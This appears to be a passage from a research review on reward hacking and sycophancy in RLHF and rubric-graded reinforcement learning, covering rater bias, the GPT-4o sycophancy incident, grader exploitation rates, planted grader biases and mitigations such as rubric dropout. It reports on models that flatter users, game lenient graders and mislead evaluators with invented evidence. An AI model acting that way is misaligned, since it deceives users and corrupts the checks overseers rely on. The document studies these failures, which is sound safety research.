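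Raters can also misjudge the errors they are checking for. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive and how complex a model's answers were. Assertive wording distorted raters' judgements of errors, and raters preferred the more assertive answers. Overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual accuracy and inconsistency. Asking raters to mark errors separately may therefore not remove the influence of tone.

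Later evidence suggests that people prefer agreement less strongly and less consistently than these early findings might imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They therefore had a language model judge both whether a user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. Its judgements matched human labels on about 92% of test examples.

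They applied this grader to three datasets. HH-RLHF contains crowdworkers' choices, Chatbot Arena contains votes from people comparing chatbots on a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries, collected to study differences in values. The last column of the table shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim.

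| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

People chose the more agreeable of two answers about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that annotators like flattery and models learn it from them.

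That conclusion seems right about the raters, but the data may still be at fault. If users are usually right, agreement and correctness usually occur together, and a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues themselves suggest. The example of length and correctness has the same ambiguity. The 59% figure is also not negligible, since people preferred longer answers by a similar margin in the comparisons used to train the length-biased reward models described earlier.

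### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a reward will make a policy more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $p$ be the share of the reference policy's answers that endorse it. Let $m_{\text{agree}}$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those answers, where $r$ is the reward model's score, and let $m_{\text{correct}}$ be the same average over the answers that do not endorse it. The optimal policy from the first section then changes the share of agreeing answers by

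$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}})}{p\,m_{\text{agree}} + (1-p)\,m_{\text{correct}}}$$

If the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correction, and $\beta = 1$, training raises agreement to 40%. If the reference policy agrees 1% of the time, the same reward raises agreement to 2.7%. Training therefore adds less agreement when the model rarely endorses the false belief beforehand.

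Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose that all corrections score 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 10. Corrections then average 1 and agreeing answers average 0.1. Under weak optimisation, with $\beta = 10$, agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 18.7%. With $\beta = 1$, it rises to 95%, because the policy concentrates on the few agreeing answers that the reward model greatly overrates. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only a lightly optimised policy, would expect agreement to fall.

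Shapira and colleagues then relate the reward to the raters' preferences. For each pair of one agreeing answer and one correction, they compute the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer, then average these over all pairs. When the Bradley-Terry model can represent people's preferences exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections if and only if this average is positive.

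The reward can favour correction on average even when people prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is unusually clear. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning is $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 \approx -0.09$, so the reward slightly favours correction. Good corrections in the comparison data can therefore outweigh a mild preference for agreement, at least when optimisation is weak.

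To test real reward models, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

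These tests strongly support the claim that the reward affects behaviour, but they do not show whether the raters caused the faults in the reward, because the researchers measured reward models and not the people whose choices trained them. A reward model could also favour a mistake because it cannot identify the right answer.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt judges the answers, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. The large gap on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, fits this. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, and across all claims the gap was slightly larger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena.

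Shapira and colleagues propose leaving the comparisons unchanged and subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers whenever the user's belief is false. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is $\beta \log(m_{\text{agree}}/m_{\text{correct}})$, if that is positive. In the example with a few overrated answers and $\beta = 1$, it is 4.4 points. They prove that this penalty yields the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum among those no more sycophantic than the reference policy. They did not train a model with the penalty. A developer would need to reliably detect both agreement and false beliefs, and a policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a belief through selective framing.

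### When raters cannot check the answer

People may also reward a wrong answer because they cannot tell that it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes such mistakes more common, using two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a question about a long story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

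For the questions, they trained one policy with a reward model fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and another with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they imitated a hurried human tester by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, with bonuses for correct judgements. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story, while programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

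| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

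Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases, although people approved of more outputs. In the first case, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded only correct outputs, correctness rose and evaluators accepted far fewer additional mistakes, which suggests that the training reward was the cause.

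However, the experiment has a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found from the code that the reward models never received the stories. The policy received only a fragment of each story, fewer than 500 tokens from texts that average about 5,000. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The policy could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have identified a correct answer, so the policy could learn little except to argue persuasively.

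Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes. They used a newer model that reasoned before answering, and they gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. They also did not rerun the programming experiment, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

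Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They say that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that they withheld the stories from the reward model because real raters have no time to check long documents.

That defence has some merit, since raters often judge answers they cannot verify. But if we accept it, the results show only that a policy can learn to mislead people when it lacks the information to answer correctly and its reward model lacks the information to check. They are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches policies to mislead. They also suggest that the problem could be fixed without changing anyone's preferences, by giving the policy and whoever grades it the information they need.

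### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on ratings from ordinary users has produced misleading behaviour in practice. The best-known case of sycophancy after such training is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

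According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

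OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward was based on.

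The case is good evidence that adding a real human signal to a reward can make a policy worse. It cannot show how much of the harm came from the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but changes that seem fine alone can cause harm together. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point under the old reward, and each of two changes adds back 0.6. With either change alone, flattery still loses 0.4 points, but with both it gains 0.2.

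Memory could have contributed to the sycophancy even if the feedback was not at fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, with no further training. OpenAI reports that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse in ChatGPT, but says it has no evidence of a broad effect. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without them, changing nothing else. Its account describes no such comparison for sycophancy.

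### Repairing the comparisons

When two features nearly always occur together, developers can create comparisons that separate them. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) did this for length in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, using counterfactual pairs, which show how an answer would look if one feature were different.

Suppose a reward model scores a 300-word answer A above a 100-word answer B. A language model rewrites A in about 100 words while keeping its meaning. If B now scores higher than the shortened A, the original preference depended on length. Kim and colleagues made several such rewrites for each pair and called the pair biased if more than half of the rewrites reversed the preference. Of 49,861 pairs, all chosen because the preferred answer was longer, 47% were biased. They then trained the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also made versions of answers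 with the same length but worse content, and trained the reward model to prefer the originals.

To test the result, they trained 3-billion-parameter policies with PPO and compared the policies' answers with those of Llama-2-7B, a larger chat model.

| Policy | Length-adjusted win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.0% | 25.7% | 2,061 |
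| Original reward model | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 12.2% | 11.3% | 1,026 |
| Reward model retrained on counterfactual pairs | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |

Answers became about half as long, and the win rate rose even without the adjustment for length. This result is stronger evidence than a better score on a fixed set of comparisons, because it comes from a policy trained on the repaired reward.

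The reward model's own results are less impressive. When people preferred a clearly shorter answer, the original model agreed with them 25% of the time and the retrained one 49%. On the first version of RewardBench, where guessing would score about 50%, its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 72% to 49%, while its accuracy on safety questions rose from 33% to 53%. All four categories ended within 3 points of chance, though Kim and colleagues describe the new results as more balanced. The retrained model may have stopped preferring longer answers without becoming much better at judging content, which leaves the policy's large improvement hard to explain.

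The method also assumes that any preference between two answers of the same length reflects the quality of their content, but the preference could just as well reflect confident wording. A reward model labels B as better than the shortened A, and no person checks the label. If that model scores confident wording higher, training on the new pairs will reinforce the same bias more strongly, because length no longer obscures it. Kim and colleagues leave tone, coherence and factual accuracy to future work, and their policy tests did not measure confidence or sycophancy, so their results cannot rule out that the gaming shifted from length to another feature.

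For sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative annotators and rebalancing the comparisons, so that agreement is not rewarded mainly in cases where users need correcting. Neither they nor Shapira and colleagues have tested changes to the raters by training a policy on the resulting data. Rebalancing also requires someone to decide which of the users' claims are true, which cannot be determined from people's preferences between answers.

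## Whether stricter graders and written criteria reduce gaming

When developers collect only people's choices between answers, they have to infer the reasons for those choices. A rubric avoids this because its author writes the reasons down before training starts. A grader, usually another language model, then decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

### From a checklist to a reward

Give criterion $k$ a weight $w_k$, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. Let $g_k$ be 1 if the grader decides that the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. The reward is

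$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a user asks how to treat a small burn, and an invented rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises cooling the burn under running water | 5 | yes | yes |
| Names two signs that call for a doctor | 3 | no, names one | yes |
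| Uses plain language | 2 | yes | yes |
| Recommends putting butter on the burn | −4 | no | yes |
| Reward | | 11/14 ≈ 0.79 | 10/14 ≈ 0.71 |

Answer A earns 4 of its 11 points by leaving out the butter.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) attributes the appeal of rubrics to the control they offer. A rubric breaks quality into goals that a person can read, whereas an overall score leaves the idea of quality implicit. This should make gaming harder, because padding or a confident tone earns nothing unless a criterion rewards it, and a developer who distrusts a high score can check which criteria produced it.

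The burn example shows two remaining weaknesses. A careless grader might give answer A the 3 points for warning signs although it names only one, which would raise its reward to 1. An answer could also meet every criterion, add that burns heal faster in direct sunlight, and still earn 1, because no criterion covers that claim. A stricter grader fixes the first problem, but the second requires a better rubric.

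### Weak and strong graders compared

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed their experiment to measure the two problems separately. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They trained it twice in each subject, changing only the grader. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model that costs substantially more to run.

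Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same rubrics, for evaluation only. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the majority of this panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92% of both. In most of its errors, the weak grader gave credit when the panel's majority did not, which happened on 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all science criteria.

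To follow gaming through training, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 steps apart and looked only at criteria that the grader credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the panel unanimously rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

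If the grader newly credits criteria with a total weight of 20, and all three judges reject criteria worth 13 of that, the rate is 65%.

| Grader used in training | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the weak-grader runs, most of what the policy had newly learned was how to get credit that the panel thought it did not deserve. Using larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did not help. The rate on medical prompts again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although these policies earned higher rewards from the panel.

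The exploitation rate is a share, so it can rise because genuine gains become rarer as well as because false ones become more common. Both seem to have happened here. In the weak medical run, the reward computed from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by the middle of training and then fell to 0.36, while the weak grader's scores kept rising. The policy still ended well above where it started, at least on the rubric's criteria.

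The researchers checked the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, using GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The score peaked at step 200 with the weak grader and then fell. Mahmoud and colleagues report that it lost 25% of its earlier gain, though the scores they list give 19%. With the strong grader, the score rose until step 350 and then held roughly steady. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with larger reward models.

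A developer who watched only the weak grader's scores would have had no reason to stop training, since those scores peaked at or just before the end of every run. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a check that needs no second grader. They show the policy the rubric, sample ten answers to each prompt, and measure how much less probable the same answers become when the policy cannot see the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to answer without the rubric as it would with it. In both weak-grader runs, the gap stopped shrinking midway, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. But the check uses the rubric as its standard, so a policy could pass it while getting worse in ways the rubric does not cover.

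### Fewer errors of the same kinds

If stricter grading merely relocated gaming, one would expect the errors that survive to look different. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by how the grader had gone wrong, and found three kinds of error in similar numbers:

- In 36% of cases the grader accepted part of a compound requirement, such as one warning sign where the criterion asks for two.
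- In 35% it credited something the answer only implied.
- In 29% it accepted a related topic or concept in place of the specific claim, such as any mention of doctors in place of the warning signs.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were almost the same for both graders, in both subjects and throughout training. The stronger grader reduced gaming without changing the kind of gaming that occurred, as proponents of better reward signals would expect.

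I would not be able to tell from these categories, however, whether the policy had changed its tactics.

The categories describe the grader's mistake, not what the policy did to cause it. A policy that moved from stock disclaimers to long, half-finished lists could leave the proportions unchanged, because both can count as partly met requirements. Language models also did the sorting, and the researchers had told them to leave out all subject matter. The stable mix is therefore good evidence that graders fail in consistent ways, but weaker evidence that policies do.

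### What the rubric left out

Even a perfect grader can only check what the rubric lists. To look beyond it, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's answers with those of the policy trained under the strong medical grader, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same models preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy lost:

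| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

One possible explanation is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and under 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing every way an answer can be wrong or tedious is much harder than listing the facts it should include. During training, the share of criteria the policy met, by weight, rose from 28% to 43% for required content but fell from 52% to 50% for avoiding errors and unwanted content. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

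Longer answers also contained more false claims. When the researchers followed individual prompts through training, answers that met more of the "should contain" criteria tended to make more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims was hardly any higher. The policy seems to have made more mistakes largely because it said more, though the extra mistakes still matter to a patient who reads them.

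The comparison between graders suggests that stricter grading reduced both kinds of gaming, although this result looks like relocated gaming. The overall rating fell in all four runs, but it fell less with the strong grader. In medicine it fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31. Answers also lengthened less under the strong grader. If the policy had made up for stricter grading by exploiting gaps in the rubric, the rating would have fallen more with the strong grader than with the weak one. The gaming that remained came from the rubric.

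Mahmoud and colleagues describe their explanation as a correlation. To test it directly, they would need to shift weight towards avoiding errors and train again, which they leave to future work. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 on HealthBench prompts, and they link the weaker effects there to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, of which 22.5% by weight concern things to avoid. But the policy never trained on those criteria, so their balance cannot explain why its answers worsened less. Each run used a single random seed. All the runs used rubrics, so the experiment cannot show whether a rubric is harder to game than an overall score from the same grader.

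### Planting a known bias in the grader

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which biases a grader has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by adding one on purpose. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is

$$\tilde R = \text{ordinary rubric score} + \alpha\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on health conversations and on a set of instruction-following tasks, with one planted bias per run.

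The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, but it started at very different times. Wang and colleagues related this timing to how strongly the feature was associated with success in the first 60 steps. They divided the odds that a successful answer showed the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. A ratio above 1 means that successful answers showed the feature more often than unsuccessful ones.

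| Planted bias | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which gaming began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the lower the ratio, the later gaming began. The order stayed the same when the researchers varied $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 1. Six runs are few, but the result fits the earlier covariance argument for relocated gaming, in which a feature changes partly because of rewards for whatever accompanies it. A short training run can therefore reveal the biases that go along with good answers but miss others, such as self-praise, which a developer who stopped at step 400 would have seen no reason to worry about.

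Once gaming began, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the fixed format. When the researchers explicitly asked for it, the model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other three features.

The experiment can also be read as a test of what happens when a developer removes one known bias. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the policy trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, while the three that had learned to exploit one scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, the policy trained without one scored 47.4, and the others scored between 36.1 and 44.4. Removing the bias clearly helped, but these scores do not show whether the policies trained without it relied more on the grader's natural biases instead. A planted bonus is also much cruder than those biases because it is large and all-or-nothing.

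Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training records for the start of gaming without seeing the planted bonus. The better version's estimates of the starting step were off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step in isolation, detected no gaming in three of the six runs.

### Dropping criteria at random

Fixed rubrics reward the same criteria throughout training, and many criteria, such as "well organised", recur across prompts. A policy that learns an easy trick for meeting one of them can reuse it wherever that criterion appears. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) aims to make such tricks less reliable by removing a random share $f$ of the criteria from the reward at every training step. All the answers to a prompt lose the same criteria, because GRPO compares those answers with one another.

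Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ and its group's average. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, the answer's advantage over its group has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

if each criterion drops out independently. Suppose one answer beats its group on a single criterion of weight 4, and another beats it by the same margin on four criteria of weight 1. Their mean advantages are equal, but the first has four times the variance, since a single draw can wipe out its whole lead. Training should therefore reinforce one-criterion tricks less steadily than broad improvements. The researchers offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

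The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded answers to prompts outside the training set. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score climbed to 72%. Its science score from the stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak. The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600, after the decline began.

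| Model and subject | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. With half the criteria dropped, the largest science policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak. Peak scores hardly changed (31.5 against 31.2 in medicine, 69.8 against 67.5 in science), so a developer who stopped at the right moment would gain little from dropout. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have beaten the late dropout runs by about 10 points. Dropout is useful mainly to developers who do not know when to stop because they cannot afford the stronger judge, which costs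 20 times as much.

Dropout doesn't correct the criteria or any grading errors, and on average it favours the same answers as before, so it is closer to a restraint on training than to a better metric. The opposite approach, putting more weight on the criteria that best separated the answers in each group, scored 27.0 in medicine, below ordinary training.

The medical gains are less certain than they appear in the table. The researchers repeated only one of these dropout settings, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria dropped. The first run scored 26.2, but the second scored 23.1, about the same as without dropout. Differences of 1 to 3 points could therefore be due to chance. The largest science model's gains of 6 to 7 points are less likely to be, since they appeared at both dropout rates.

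A variant of ordinary dropout drops similarly worded criteria together. If three criteria restate one requirement and each is dropped independently half the time, all three disappear only one time in eight, and otherwise the policy can still be rewarded for the same trick. Dropping them as a block removes the requirement half the time. This raised the stronger judge's score by 0.8 to 2.8 points more than ordinary dropout did. The largest gain came from the repeated medical setting, though, where ordinary dropout had scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair of runs.

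### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropout leaves gaps in a rubric where they are. RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Rubric Armor*, tries to close them before training begins. Language models play all the parts:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should pass every criterion and yet fail the task.
2. The grader checks that the answer really does earn full marks.
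3. A quality judge, who sees neither the rubric nor the score, checks that the flaw is real and serious.
4. A repair agent revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact.

The cycle runs up to seven times but stops early after three rounds without an accepted change. In one of the paper's examples, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. The attacker's answer names Paris but places it in Asia, so the repaired rubric also checks the continent.

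On nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. Most of the gain depended on having the attacker write an actual answer, since accuracy was only 71.7% when it just described possible flaws. The number of criteria barely grew, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

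Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small policies on 2,000 real user requests. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a judge compares a policy's answers with a reference model's.

| Policy | Before training | Rubrics written in one go | Best rival method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
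| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons across three such tests, although its lead over the best competing method was often small. It also had the highest average score for all three policies on the hard part of HealthBench, which was graded with criteria not used in training.

None of this measures gaming directly. The researchers report no exploitation rate or curve of quality over training, and they call their evidence on reward hacking indirect. The repairs also cover only the flaws that an attacker proposes and a judge considers serious. That includes an error such as placing Paris in Asia, but probably not an otherwise sound answer that is three times too long, although conciseness was the quality that fell furthest in the Scale AI experiment.

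### Whether the reference judges share the graders' tastes

All these experiments use language models to catch other language models' mistakes. If the reference judges reward the same features as the grader, they will count some gaming as improvement, just as an ensemble misses an error that all its members share.

Biases shared by the grader and the panel would mostly lower the measured exploitation rate. If they all credit an empty disclaimer, for example, that credit is not counted as rejected. Shared biases therefore cannot explain why the rate rose from 39% to 65%, and the true rate may be higher.

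The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model's verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject, using macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies passes and fails and has a maximum of 100. The panel's members scored between 79 and 81, roughly the level at which human experts agree with one another. The weak grader scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, but the strong grader scored 80 in both. The experts' labels therefore give little reason to trust the panel over the strong grader when it rejects a credit that the strong grader gave, and some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that it rejected may have been correct. The experts also judged only answers from older OpenAI models, whereas biases that the graders share would do the most harm on answers from a policy trained against a grader for hundreds of steps.

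Yang, Guo and colleagues rely on a different defence, that a constant bias in the judge would shift its whole curve up or down and so could not make quality appear to fall while the training score rises. This is correct, but they concede that a bias that changes with the policy could. If the stronger judge penalised long, heavily formatted answers more than readers would, its scores would drop as the policy's answers grew longer, even if readers found them just as useful.

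The judges' preference for the original model is the finding most open to this objection. Although they judged without a rubric, their instructions asked for a separate rating of conciseness and said that an answer listing many items with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate one. The instructions also tied the correctness rating to the number of false claims, so a long answer scores lower than a short one with the same proportion of errors. These standards are reasonable, but they amount to a second rubric that penalises what the first one encouraged.

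CHERRL allows a rare check on model judges because its gaming is known to come from a planted bias. One such judge is used in Arena-Hard, a test in which a language model compares answers in pairs. Among the policies trained on instructions, the one that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5 and the one trained without the bias scored 8.5, although the self-praising policy was much worse at following instructions. Among the policies trained on health conversations, the self-praising one scored lower, with 8.5 compared to 10.6. A model judge can evidently miss gaming in one setting and penalise it in another.

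RubricArmor uses GPT-4.1-mini as the training grader and GPT-4.1, a model from the same family, as the final judge. Any preference the two share would inflate the measured gains over the untrained policies. It would affect the comparison with rival rubrics less, because the policies trained on those rubrics had the same grader.

Human readers could settle much of this with modest effort. Doctors could compare medical answers from the original and trained models without knowing which was which, and check the claims in each. If they too preferred the original model's answers, the evidence for losses outside the rubric would no longer depend on the wording of the judges' instructions.

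## Whether removing or penalising a rewarded behaviour ends it

A developer who traces an unwanted behaviour to a particular reward can remove that reward or penalise the behaviour. Both affect what further training reinforces, but the policy has already learned the behaviour, and its answers may already be in the training data for the next model.

### Creature words in the GPT-5 models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit, mentioning goblins and gremlins, through several models. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, the company found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which it did not find especially alarming. The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, mostly among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but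 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI had trained this personality with a separate reward. When the company compared answers to the same task with and without creature words, the reward was higher for answers with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. A goblin metaphor is one way of being playful, so the reward wasn't wildly wrong, but it favoured particular words when its designers wanted a generally playful manner.

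The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, yet during training the words also spread to answers without those instructions, by nearly the same relative proportion. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so a habit learned in one setting can easily appear in another. OpenAI describes how later training could then strengthen it:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word.
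3. The word becomes more common in the answers that the model generates during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning makes the model even more likely to use the word.

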